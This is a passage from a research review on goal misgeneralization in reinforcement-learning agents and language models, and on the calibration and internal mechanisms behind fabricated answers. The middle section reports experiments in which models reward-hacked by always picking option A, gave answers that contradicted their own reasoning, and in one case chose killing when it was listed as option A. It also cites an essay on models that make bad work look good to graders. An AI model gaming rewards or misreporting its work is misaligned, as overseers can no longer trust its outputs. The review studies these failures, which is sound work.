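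Even two parts of the same agent can learn different proxies. The agents in these experiments had an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. Langosco and colleagues showed the CoinRun critic 950 images from different stages of the levels. Its estimates were much higher near the end of a level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the wall at the end permeable, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. The actor had learned to go right and the critic had learned to value the wall, although only the coin had ever earned a reward.

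This explanation also applies to systems that aren't agents. Shah and colleagues also describe an image classifier whose designers deliberately trained it only on pictures of wolves in snow. It then labelled any animal in snow a wolf. They suggest that the pneumonia detectors mentioned earlier could be said to pursue the goal of recognizing the hospital. If so, goal misgeneralization includes much of what other researchers call spurious correlation or shortcut learning.

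### Colour, shape and luck

The agent that chose the yellow gem seemed to show that such agents favour colour over shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents to find out why. They first found that, in the original set-up, the program that shrank the images for the agent made the lines vanish about half the time but the gems only about a fifth of the time. They removed this difference and used smaller mazes, in which a trained agent needed 4 steps on average to reach an object and an agent moving at random needed 96.

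The researchers trained 100 agents on the yellow line, changing only the random seed, the number that determines a network's starting weights and the order of its training levels. Most agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line. When they made the line green, many agents preferred the line and others still preferred the gem.

The likely reason is that the agents receive each image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue light. Yellow appears in both the red and the green grid, so an agent can find a yellow line with either. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that agents relying on the green grid went to the green line, while those relying on the red grid went to the gem. They also tested this by training 100 agents against a black background and letting them choose between a red line and a green one. Roughly equal numbers preferred each colour. The strength of an agent's preference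 for green over red explained a little over half of the variation in its preference for the yellow gem over the red line. This supports the explanation but leaves room for other causes.

Some agents were unlike any of the others. For example, of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A developer who trained a single agent could not tell whether it was typical.

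DeepSeek-V3 gave different answers when asked repeatedly for Kalai's birthday, which showed that it was guessing. A trained maze agent usually makes the same choice every time, so researchers can see that its goal is arbitrary only by training it again with a different seed.

### Goals left over from earlier training

Modern AI systems go through several stages of training, and a goal learned in one stage may affect what the system learns in the next. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with agents that learned to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. They first trained 12 agents, one for each combination of colour (red, blue or black) and shape (cross, diamond, plus or ring). They then trained a copy of each agent on each of the eight red and black objects, which gave 96 two-stage agents and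 108 agents in total.

They tested every agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which one it reached first. Adding one new colour and two new shapes gave 24 objects and therefore 276 pairs, and each agent made 100 attempts at each pair. The agents had always trained with a single goal, so training did not require them to have consistent preferences between objects.

The agents' preferences were fairly consistent anyway. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score, like a chess rating, so that the difference between two scores predicts how often the agent chooses one object over the other. Scores calculated from three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. This figure covers a larger set of nearly 300 agents, including some that trained with a second, worthless object in the maze. It shows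 that one can predict an agent's choices from its other choices, but not that one can predict them from its training.

In these mazes, shape usually mattered more than colour. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses of any colour to red objects of other shapes. One exception was an agent trained on a red diamond, which mostly went for red objects.

Agents continued to favour the colour and shape of their first goal after training on a second, even if the second goal had neither. If the two goals had a feature in common, the agents valued that feature more strongly and learned to value the new feature less than they otherwise would have. For example, an agent that had learned to pursue red crosses would learn little about black from later training on black crosses, because it could already find them by their shape. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals *blocking*.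 A rat that has learned that a tone predicts food learns little about a light that later appears together with the tone.

### Predicting the goal from the training

Brown and Young also built a model, *latent policy gradients*, that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. It replaces the 4.8 million weights of the agent's network with ten numbers, one for each of the four colours and six shapes, and simulates how training changes those numbers.

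The value of an object is

v = φ · Sw

where w is the list of ten numbers and φ marks which colour and shape the object has. S is a table that sets how quickly the agent learns each feature and how far learning about one affects another. If a maze contains objects a and b, the probability that the agent reaches a first is

e^(v_a) / (e^(v_a) + e^(v_b) + 1)

The 1 in the denominator allows for the agent reaching neither. To simulate a stage of training, the model repeatedly adjusts w in the direction that makes reaching the goal more likely. A bonus for randomness, with strength τ, makes the goal's value settle at 1/τ instead of growing without limit. The second stage starts with the numbers from the end of the first.

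In the simplest case, with no second object in the maze, a full stage of training changes w by

(1/τ − v_g) · Sᵀφ_g / ‖Sᵀφ_g‖²

where φ_g marks the goal's features and v_g is its value before the stage begins. The first bracket is the gap that training still has to close, and the rest shares it out among the features.

A simplified example shows why old goals persist. Suppose the agent learns all features equally fast, and learning about one doesn't affect the others. Each feature's value starts at zero, and a goal's value, the sum of its features' values, settles at 2. Training on a red cross raises red and cross to 1 each. A black cross then already has a value of 1 because of its shape, so training on it adds only 1 more, split equally between black and cross. The agent ends with cross at 1.5, red at 1 and black at 0.5. It now prefers red to black, although black was paired with the reward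 more recently. If it had trained only on black crosses, black would have reached 1.

The full model has 57 adjustable values, which Brown and Young fitted to all the agents together. It predicted the preferred object for 79% of pairs, excluding attempts in which an agent reached neither object. A version that used only the last stage of training predicted 72%. When the predictions also had to account for agents reaching neither object, the figures were 88% for the full model and 77% for the last-stage version. The fit was almost as good for agents whose training histories Brown and Young had held back, so the model had not simply memorized its data.

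The fitted table also explains the two red agents. Its measure of how strongly each feature drives learning is 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamonds, so red is outweighed by a cross but not by a diamond.

The order of the stages mattered less than the model's design might suggest. Brown and Young found that swapping two goals that shared a feature sometimes changed the final preferences significantly, but a version of the model that ignored order predicted nearly as well as the full one. They also trained only one agent per training history, in one kind of maze. The agents' preference for shape shouldn't be taken as a general rule, because Langosco and colleagues' agents preferred colour, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek traced part of that colour preference to the way computers store colours. The finding that a learner's history helps determine which goal it learns from an ambiguous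 reward is more likely to apply elsewhere.

### Do language models learn wrong goals?

Plaut writes that he knows of demonstrations of goal misgeneralization only in video games, and of no systematic study of it in language models. Such a study is hard because most training data is secret.

Shah and colleagues had described one case in a language model, though it involved a prompt rather than training in the usual sense. They gave Gopher, a large model from DeepMind, ten example conversations about expressions such as "j + o − 6". Every example had two unknown values, and the model asked the user for both before answering. Given "6 + 2", Gopher asked, "What's 6?" When the user replied "6", it correctly answered 8. It could do the sum, but it behaved as though its task was to ask at least one question first. The prompt also instructed it to give the answer once it knew all the values, so the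 instructions favoured the intended goal even though the examples didn't.

These cases show that the failure is possible but not how common it is. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) notes that the game experiments used test situations very different from the training data. They therefore provide no evidence of goal misgeneralization in more realistic settings, according to the review. Shah and colleagues caution that they designed many of their examples to produce the failure.

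Two papers from 2026 report experiments that come closer to CoinRun because they train the language model itself. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned school maths problems into multiple-choice questions and always put the correct answer at option A. They rewarded models for choosing the correct option and using the required format. Solving the problem and choosing A therefore earned the same reward on all 1,266 training questions. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with shuffled options, and compared them with models trained on shuffled options throughout.

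Many of the models learned to choose A. Llama 3.1 8B chose it 94% of the time and got only 31% of the questions right, compared with 82% after training on shuffled options. Larger Qwen models mostly kept solving the problems, even though the reward was the same. In some models, the habit also spread to other subjects. When Mishra and colleagues asked a small Qwen model to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work, it chose killing in 42 of 50 attempts when killing was option A, and never when it was option B. This was a single prompt, but the swap shows that the model was responding to the answer's position, not its content.

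In some cases the models worked out the right answer and then chose a different one. On a question about how much more one juice box cost than another, a Qwen model with 3 billion weights correctly calculated 2 dollars, which was option D, but answered A. According to another language model used as a judge, this model's reasoning supported the right answer but its choice was wrong on 66% of the test questions. A stricter check, which looked only at the last number in the reasoning, gave 19%. After 200 more training steps with shuffled options, some models returned to normal, but others still chose A too often, especially on questions outside mathematics.

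This experiment meets most of the definition. The reward was correct for every question, and at least some of the models could still solve the problems. But it is doubtful whether "choose A" is a goal. Shah and colleagues required their own examples to involve some non-trivial task that the system does almost perfectly, and picking the first option is trivial. Under the test Langosco and colleagues proposed, a fixed rule with no aim would explain a long run of As very well. The CoinRun agent also uses its skill at jumping to reach the wrong place, whereas the Qwen model's arithmetic contributes nothing to its choice of A. The result is strong evidence that language models can learn the wrong behavior from an ambiguous reward while keeping the relevant ability, but it is a borderline case of pursuing a wrong goal.

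In the second paper, *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026), Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues built a model with two ready-made behaviors. They labelled simple science questions either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", then fine-tuned a small Gemma model on example answers from two characters. Alice answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, while Bob did the reverse. After fine-tuning, the model answered as each character about half the time.

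Next they used reinforcement learning only on questions labelled A, rewarding correct answers. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on A questions rose from 40% to 63%, close to the original model's 65%, and its accuracy on B questions fell from 40% to zero. The questions were the same apart from the label, so the model hadn't lost the knowledge it needed. Training on B questions had the opposite effect.

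In another version, the labels were years, and each character answered questions up to a certain year and refused later ones. Training on questions from 2025 and then from 2026 taught the model to answer questions from each year in turn, but it still refused every question from 2027. Regular training updates would not prevent this kind of failure, because each update would fix only the period it covered.

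Barzdukas and colleagues support these experiments with a small mathematical model of how reinforcement learning selects among behaviours that a system already has. Each behaviour i has a weight w_i, the probability that the system uses it, and earns an average reward r_i. Training changes an underlying score η_i, from which the model calculates the weight, at the rate

w_i · (r_i − R̄)

where R̄ is the average reward over all behaviours. Any behaviour that earns less than the best one eventually dies out. If two behaviours are tied for best, the one that starts with the larger weight gains faster and increases its lead. So when two goals earn the same reward, this kind of training doesn't leave the balance between them unchanged. It strengthens whichever one the system was already more inclined to follow.

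The Alice and Bob experiment also falls short as an example of goal misgeneralization, but for a different reason from the multiple-choice one. The trained model answers one set of questions skilfully and refuses the other, which could be described as pursuing the goal "answer only A questions". But the fine-tuning examples taught it to refuse, so its training as a whole did not reward only the right behaviour. A model that answered every question would have earned just as much as Alice on the A questions, but the researchers gave the trained model no examples of that behaviour. They call the construction artificial and present it as proof that a model can succeed in training and still behave badly elsewhere in this way. It doesn't show that a language model would develop such a split by itself.

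For models in everyday use, the main difficulty is establishing that the reward was correct. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* attributes much of the bad behaviour of current models to poor incentives in reinforcement learning, which arise when graders can't easily check the work. If a model learned to make bad work look good because graders rewarded that, it has not misgeneralized. The essay leaves open how much of this behaviour would remain if the grading were perfect, and only that remainder could be goal misgeneralization.

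## How networks behave on inputs unlike their training data

If fabrication and goal misgeneralization are both confident extrapolation, a network given an unfamiliar input should extend a pattern from its training and assign the result a high probability. Researchers first studied this in image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into a fixed set of classes, and their early results seemed to conflict.

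### Far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a common type of classifier has almost 100% confidence in its answer if the input is extreme enough. A classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities, the highest of which is its *confidence*. The theorem covers networks built from *ReLUs*, units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every score is a linear function of the input.

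Suppose we multiply an input x by a larger and larger number α. Eventually αx stays in one region for good, and there the score for class k is α(v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k and a_k no longer change. If k is the class whose score grows fastest, the confidence is

1 / (1 + Σ e^(α(v_l − v_k) · x + a_l − a_k))

where the sum runs over all the other classes l. As α grows, every term in the sum shrinks towards zero and the confidence approaches 1, for almost any starting x. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a standard correction for overconfidence, doesn't prevent this.

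The theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixels have a maximum brightness and a real picture can't be scaled up forever. Hein and colleagues therefore also measured confidence on ordinary pictures. A network trained on photographs of ten kinds of object had an average confidence of 95% on new photographs of the same kinds, 80% on pictures of house numbers and 82.5% on random noise. Spreading its probability evenly across the ten classes would have given 10%. When they trained the network to be unsure about noise, its confidence fell to 10% on noise and 26% on house numbers, but stayed at 76% on photographs of other objects. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proved that adding one extra class to the output stops confidence in the original classes from growing without limit.

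Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) reported the opposite tendency in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. As inputs became less like the training data, the networks' predictions drifted towards a constant, which was close to the best guess a network could make without using its input. With ten equally common classes, that guess gives each class a probability of 10%. They found the pattern on eight datasets, with images and text and with three training objectives.

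The proposed explanation is that a network's later layers respond strongly to patterns of activity that were common in training. An unfamiliar input produces activity that matches those patterns poorly, so the signal weakens from layer to layer, and the output depends mostly on constants built into the layers. In a trained network, these constants alone produce roughly the best guess the network could make if it had to give the same answer to every input.

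The two findings are compatible, because the theorem concerns inputs scaled far beyond any real picture, while Kang and colleagues used sketches, rotated digits and blurred or noisy photographs. Hein and colleagues also measured lower confidence on unfamiliar pictures, though it stayed far above 10%.

One of Kang and colleagues' exceptions looks more like a proxy goal. They trained a network to estimate people's ages from photographs, then added speckled noise to the pictures. The network's estimates went up instead of drifting towards the average age. The researchers suspect that it had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, the unfamiliar pictures contained a feature the network relied on, and it applied the pattern it had learned to them.

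A network's constant guess on unfamiliar inputs can be cautious or incautious, depending on how the network was trained. Kang and colleagues set up a task that gave 1 point for naming the right class, −4 for a wrong class and 0 for abstaining. With ten classes, always naming the same one scores 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 points on average. As the pictures got noisier, the predictions of a network trained to predict these points drifted towards −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, so it abstained more often. A standard classifier also drifted towards a constant prediction, but abstaining had never been the right answer in its training, and it kept naming classes.

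These experiments cover inputs that look unfamiliar, but unfamiliar appearance is not the main difficulty with an invented birthday or a moved coin. A question about a stranger's birthday is worded like many other questions. A CoinRun level with the coin in the middle is made of familiar parts, and novelty detectors often miss the change. Kang and colleagues also did not study agents that act over many steps, leaving them to future work.

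### Confident wording and high probability

A language model can state a date without hedging while assigning it a low probability, as DeepSeek-V3 appears to have done when it gave three different birthdays for Kalai. Researchers therefore need to measure something other than a model's tone to find out whether it extrapolates confidently.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) asked a model each question 50 times and grouped the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. The share of answers in the largest group is the model's *semantic confidence*. A model is calibrated in this sense if its semantic confidence matches how often the most common answer is right. For example, among questions where its confidence is 70%, that answer should be right 70% of the time.

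In more than 650 evaluations on trivia, difficult factual questions and mathematics, nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, even those with fewer than a billion weights. The explanation extends the argument that pretraining keeps δ small. An overconfident model could reduce its loss by lowering the probability of its most likely answers, but only if the network can predict which answer it is likely to give before it produces the first word. That is hard when the answer depends on several steps of reasoning. Base models that reasoned through maths problems were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but many of the 50 attempts ended in a different one.

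So a base model can invent a birthday without being overconfident. But the theory covers only questions like those in the training data, including gaps within that data, so it can't be relied on to predict behaviour under distribution shift. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

Post-training often worsens calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B, an open model. The base version and a version fine-tuned on example answers were better calibrated than a version that had also learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Fine-tuning on examples uses the same loss as pretraining. Learning from preferences uses a different loss, which lacks the same pressure to correct probabilities that are too high.

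Two further findings suggest what chat training changes. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that rewording a question affected the answers of Llama 2's chat version more than those of its base version. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that chat models are also significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it. Neither effect is related to how much the model knows about the question.

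The probabilities that chat models assign to their answers help predict whether those answers are correct, even when the probabilities are miscalibrated. In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) gave 14 chat models multiple-choice questions from five collections, about 600,000 prompts in total, and recorded the probability of the letter each model chose. Most models were clearly overconfident, and the more accurate ones were no better calibrated. But a miscalibrated model's probabilities can still separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, for example if it gives 90% to every right answer and 80% to every wrong one.

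Plaut and colleagues measured this separation as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The result was 52% for Falcon 7B, the least accurate model, and 86% for GPT-4 Turbo, the most accurate. Across the 14 models, separation rose with accuracy (correlation 0.83). The researchers then used 20 questions with known answers to choose a threshold below which a model would abstain. When a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 2, abstaining raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score from 1.7 to 27.0 points per 100 questions.

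They conclude that fine-tuning distorts a model's information about uncertainty without erasing it. However, a choice between four letters is easier to analyse than free writing, where a low probability may only mean that the answer can be phrased in many ways. In *When are likely answers right?*, Zenn and Geiping compared the probability of whole answers with their correctness. They often found a relationship, but it depended on the task, the model and the method of choosing words from the model's probabilities.

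Goal misgeneralization has no direct equivalent of these measurements. If a CoinRun agent gives "move right" a probability of 99%, that is how likely it is to move right, not how certain it is that the designers wanted it to reach the wall. "Confident" therefore describes the agent's steady behaviour, whereas for a language model it can refer to wording, probabilities or both.

### Associations that training cannot test

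Many false answers extend a pattern, though an invented birthday does not. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalization or Hallucination?* that some of these answers come from the same process as correct generalization. Suppose a model learns that several people in a certain country speak French, and that Raul lives there too. It will tend to infer that Raul speaks French. If the others code in Java instead, it will tend to infer that Raul codes in Java.

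To test this, they fine-tuned five open models with 7 to 9 billion weights on statements about people with made-up names. For a fifth of the people, the training text gave a pair of facts, such as a city and a language. For the rest, it gave only the city, and the researchers tested whether the model would predict the matching language. In four other versions, the pairing was arbitrary: countries with programming languages, professions with colours, sports with music, and cities with the wrong languages.

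The score was the average rank of the matching answer among ten candidates, with 0 being the most probable. The five models scored between 0.00 and 0.13 for real cities and languages, and between 0.15 and 4.55 for the arbitrary pairings. A model that had learned only what type of answer to give, and picked at random among the five candidates of that type, would average 2. Gemma's 0.19 for programming languages therefore shows a strong association, while OLMo's 1.84 for colours shows hardly any. Half of the 20 results for arbitrary pairings were below 1. The models could learn such associations from as few as four people per group, but not equally well in every case.

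Huang and colleagues explain the effect with a much simpler, single-layer model. It stores what it learns in a table of weights, W, which links people to answers. Training can adjust W directly or adjust two smaller components whose product is W, as in ordinary language models. The two versions can represent the same facts, and both learn the training facts perfectly, but they behave differently on Raul.

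When training adjusts W directly, it favours the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. No training example requires a link between Raul and any programming language, so the model ends up with no preference among them. When training adjusts the two components, it favours a solution with a small *nuclear norm*, a measure that tends to be low when a few shared patterns account for most of the table. Reusing the pattern of Raul's neighbours keeps the norm lower than treating him as a special case. On a scale where every training fact beats its rivals by at least 1, the unseen answer then beats its rivals by at least

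min(√(m_train / m_test), 1)

where m_train is the number of people in a group with both facts and m_test is the number with only one. If a fifth of the people have both, the margin is at least √(0.2/0.8), or 0.5. A single person with both facts is enough to make it positive. Whether one fact has anything to do with the other doesn't enter the formula.

The proof assumes that the model always gives the person and the relation equal attention, and it may not apply to networks with many layers. The experiments show the behaviour in large models, but they don't show that the nuclear norm explains it there.

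A proxy goal looks like the same kind of association. The coin and the right-hand end of the level always occurred together in CoinRun's training levels, as the country and Java did in the training text. Both are cases of underdetermination, in which more than one answer fits the training data and the way training works favours one of them.

The parallel is weaker at test time. Nothing the model has been given suggests that Raul doesn't code in Java. Java is a reasonable guess from its training text, and the model's mistake is to present it as fact. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, runs past a visible coin. The parallel would be closer if the model were given the fact that Raul codes in Python and still answered "Java". Huang and colleagues' theory is also about learning from stated facts rather than from rewards.

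### Following a habit against the evidence

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested something close to that in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*. In one of their examples, a person wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, even though the car has to be there. Hu and colleagues suggest that text about short distances mentions walking so often that this association outweighs the purpose of the trip.

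They wrote 500 everyday questions of this kind, each with two options. In one, a tester is waiting to check a trailer's brakes, and the options are to tow the trailer there or walk over without it. The error rates were 3.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 8.8% for GPT-5.2, 16.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 36.4% for DeepSeek V3.2 without step-by-step reasoning.

A larger test used 2,925 questions about scientists. Each question described a person in terms that fitted two similar scientists, then added one fact that ruled out one of them. For example, a description might fit both Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi but add that the person did not formulate special relativity. When the prompt named the two scientists but included no profiles of them, the models chose wrongly in 2.5% to 37.2% of cases, depending on the model and how much reasoning it did. With profiles included, six of the eight model settings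 made no errors, and the worst error rate was 3.4%.

Hu and colleagues also asked about the relevant facts separately. With little reasoning, Claude got 23.9% of the main questions wrong, and in 61% of those errors it answered both factual questions correctly. More reasoning reduced its error rate to 6.2%. Claude often failed to use facts it could state correctly, so these errors don't fit well with the account of fabrication as missing knowledge.

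The researchers' explanation is that a shortcut wins if it was common enough in pretraining. In their model, the probability of the shortcut answer divided by that of the correct answer is roughly at least

(π_s / π_c) × (q_s / q_c)

where π_s and π_c are the frequencies of the shortcut and the correct association in the pretraining text, and q_s and q_c are the probabilities of the corresponding answers once the model has followed each association. The derivation assumes that the rest of the prompt doesn't shift the balance between the two associations. That comes close to assuming the failure it is meant to explain, and the researchers acknowledge that stronger evidence in the prompt can overcome a shortcut. They could not measure the frequencies either, because the training data of the commercial models are secret.

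A simple preference for famous names doesn't explain the errors. The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61% of questions, yet every model setting made fewer errors on those questions than on the others. Hu and colleagues think the shortcuts are more specific links between people and their awards, institutions or fields. Their evidence is behavioural, so it can't show which associations were active inside the models.

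The errors were also consistent. On the scientist questions, Hu and colleagues tried to use *semantic entropy*, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning, to detect a small Llama model's mistakes. It separated right from wrong answers barely better than chance, scoring 0.53 where chance is 0.5. Asking again would rarely expose these mistakes, though it would expose many invented birthdays. In that respect they are closer to the errors of the maze agents, which usually made the same choice every time. They also resemble goal misgeneralization in that the decisive information is available and the model can often use it. But it is unknown whether pretraining or later training rewarded the right behaviour in such cases, so they don't clearly meet the definition.

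### A birthday and a coin

A small calculation shows why more data helps with one kind of gap and not the other. An ideal reasoner with no evidence about a person's birthday gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, or about 0.27%. Suppose each new page of text has a one-in-a-million chance of mentioning the birthday. The chance that at least one page mentions it is 63% after a million pages and over 99% after five million. If such pages are right 90% of the time and otherwise give a random wrong date, the first one raises the probability of the date it gives from 0.27% to 90%. The singleton rate estimates how often a collection still lacks such facts.

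Now imagine a reasoner that is unsure whether the reward in CoinRun comes from the coin or from the right-hand end. Because of its built-in leanings, it starts at odds of 70 to 30 in favour of the right-hand end. Each level it sees changes the odds according to Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × P(level | right-hand end) / P(level | coin)

If the coin is at the right-hand end, both goals predict the same reward at the same moment, so the fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same. After 100,000 such levels, they are still 70 to 30. In the next level, the coin is in the middle, and the reward arrives at the coin. Suppose this would be almost certain if the goal were the coin, but would have a 1% chance, perhaps through a glitch, if the goal were the right-hand end. The odds become 0.7 to 30, so the probability that the coin is the goal is now about 98%.

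| | Birthday | Coin |
|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 0.27% for each date | 70% right-hand end, 30% coin |
| More data of the same kind | Eventually supplies the date | Changes nothing |
| What settles it | A page that states the date | A level that separates the two goals |

By the same calculation, a reasoner that gave the coin a 30% chance of being the goal would collect it on the way to the wall whenever that took little effort. Langosco and colleagues' trained agent generally ran past the coin, so it did not behave as if it were weighing two possible goals.

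### Why networks are not ideal reasoners

Real training departs from Bayes' rule even when the data are uninformative. In Barzdukas and colleagues' model of reinforcement learning, each additional identical level would make the 70-to-30 preference more extreme, even though it adds no evidence.

One informative level may not be enough for a network, because training changes weights in small steps and does not discard a possible goal as soon as an example contradicts it. The maze agents, for example, kept relying on location after the cheese began to appear in other places. An ideal reasoner would also represent both possibilities at once, but in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's experiments much of the uncertainty appeared as differences between networks trained with different random seeds.

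The even spread over 365 dates is an idealization too. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) tested GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek's chat model on ten prompts about chance events, such as rolling a six-sided die. The models always gave a possible result, but the probabilities they assigned consistently differed from the true odds. A model with no information about a birthday may likewise favour some dates for reasons unrelated to the person.

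Good calibration does not rule out such distortions, because it is measured with averages over many questions, not by whether the answers are consistent with each other. An ideal reasoner would never be less confident about a logically easier question than about a harder one. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* reports that language models were less confident about the easier question 31% of the time, and that common methods of improving calibration did not remove these contradictions.

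## What happens inside a language model when it fabricates

A language model that invents a person's birthday may have no internal sign that it lacks the date, or it may have such a sign and answer anyway. The output looks the same in both cases, so researchers have searched for internal activity that distinguishes questions a model can answer from questions it can't, and then altered that activity to see whether the reply changes.

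### Known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found features that indicate whether a model recognizes a name. They asked two sizes of Google's open model Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and left out the rest.

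They looked for the features with *sparse autoencoders*, separate networks that break a model's internal activity into a few patterns, or features, from a large dictionary. For each feature, they took the share of known names that activated it and subtracted the share of unknown names that did. A feature active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. They then chose the features whose lowest score across the four types of name was highest, which ruled out features that worked for only one type, such as athletes. One of the chosen features responds to known names such as "Michael Jordan" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", while another responds to unknown names such as "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

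Steering showed that these features affect what the model does. The chat version of the smaller Gemma refused some of 100 questions about unknown names. When the researchers strengthened the unknown-name feature, the model refused almost all of them, and even a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but in one case it led the model to make up an answer about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown, after the model had declined to answer the same question without steering. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma and in a Llama model.

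Ferrando and colleagues found both features in the base model, before any chat training. They infer that chat training taught the model to refuse by using a distinction the model had already learned in pretraining.

The features also affect how the model retrieves facts. Language models contain *attention heads*, which copy information from one position in the text to another. Some heads move a fact about a name to the end of the question, where the answer begins. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made them attend less to a known name, so the feature interferes with recall as well as prompting a refusal.

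Another feature is normally active on text about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. When the chat model chose to answer a question, this feature's activity just before the reply separated wrong answers from right ones with a score of 0.73, where 0.5 is chance. The model's internal activity therefore carried some information about whether its answer would be wrong.

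These features may not reliably control other models. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino found a similar feature in a Qwen model with 27 billion weights, but steering with it had no effect on whether the model refused appropriately. Removing 200 features at once raised wrong answers about known names from 62% to 77% and lowered right answers from 8% to zero.

### Three prompts to Claude 3.5 Haiku

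In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how such features interact in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a replacement model that imitates Haiku using 30 million features, many of which represent recognizable concepts. For a given prompt, they drew a graph of which features strengthened or weakened others as the replacement model produced its reply. They tested these interactions by changing the same features in Haiku itself.

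One prompt asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, a name Haiku did not recognize. Without the usual chat format, Haiku continued the sentence and said that he plays pickleball. In the chat format, it apologized and said it could find no record of him. In the graph for the apology, features related to sport promoted naming a sport, while competing "can't answer" features promoted the apology. The "can't answer" features received input from features active in any conversation between a user and the assistant, so they appear to be on by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthened them further.

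When the researchers asked about Michael Jordan instead, Haiku answered "Basketball". Features related to Jordan activated "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" group. Activating the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt made Haiku name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Suppressing them in the Jordan prompt sometimes produced replies such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

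The third prompt asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. Haiku named a famous image recognition paper that other people had written. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the same question about Josh Batson, one of their co-authors, Haiku said it couldn't confidently name one. The answers differed because Karpathy's name activated some of the same "known" features as Jordan's, though more weakly, and these suppressed the "can't answer" features. When the researchers turned the "known" features down far enough, Haiku declined to name a paper by Karpathy too.

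Recognizing a name is a good but imperfect sign that the model can answer a question about it. This may help explain why invented references are so common even though publications tend to appear many times in training data. The model has often seen the author's name, and recognizing it suppresses the default refusal, but the model can't recall the particular title.

Lindsey and colleagues warn that this circuit is only part of the explanation. They usually had to push features far beyond their natural level to change a reply, and activating the unfamiliar-name features in the Jordan prompt was not enough to make Haiku refuse. The replacement model also only approximates Haiku, and the method gave them a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The three prompts show that this kind of failure can happen, but not what share of Haiku's fabrications it causes.

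### Errors that resemble recall

In the Karpathy case, the model recognized the name but did not have the answer. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan et al., 2025) studies a related case, in which a familiar name leads the model to a specific wrong answer. A model that has often seen Barack Obama mentioned together with Chicago may say that he was born there. When it says that Brenda Johnston, an unknown person, was born in Portland, it has no such association to draw on.

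To separate the two, they gave an 8-billion-weight Llama model 12,293 factual questions. They then blocked the flow of information from the name to the place where the answer begins, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They called an error *associated* if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and *unassociated* if it was smaller. The model gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

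Inside the model, associated errors looked much like correct answers. Both depended heavily on the same layers, and the name produced about equally strong activity in both. Existing detection methods scored 0.86 to 0.93 at distinguishing unassociated errors from correct answers, but 0.48 to 0.69 for associated errors, in some cases no better than chance. Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal activity mainly shows whether the model is recalling something, not whether the recalled information is true.

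The comparison is partly circular, because the researchers used the model's reliance on the name to define the two groups. They acknowledge this and point to separate tests in which they disrupted activity at the name and at the end of the question. These disruptions also had similar effects on associated errors and correct answers.

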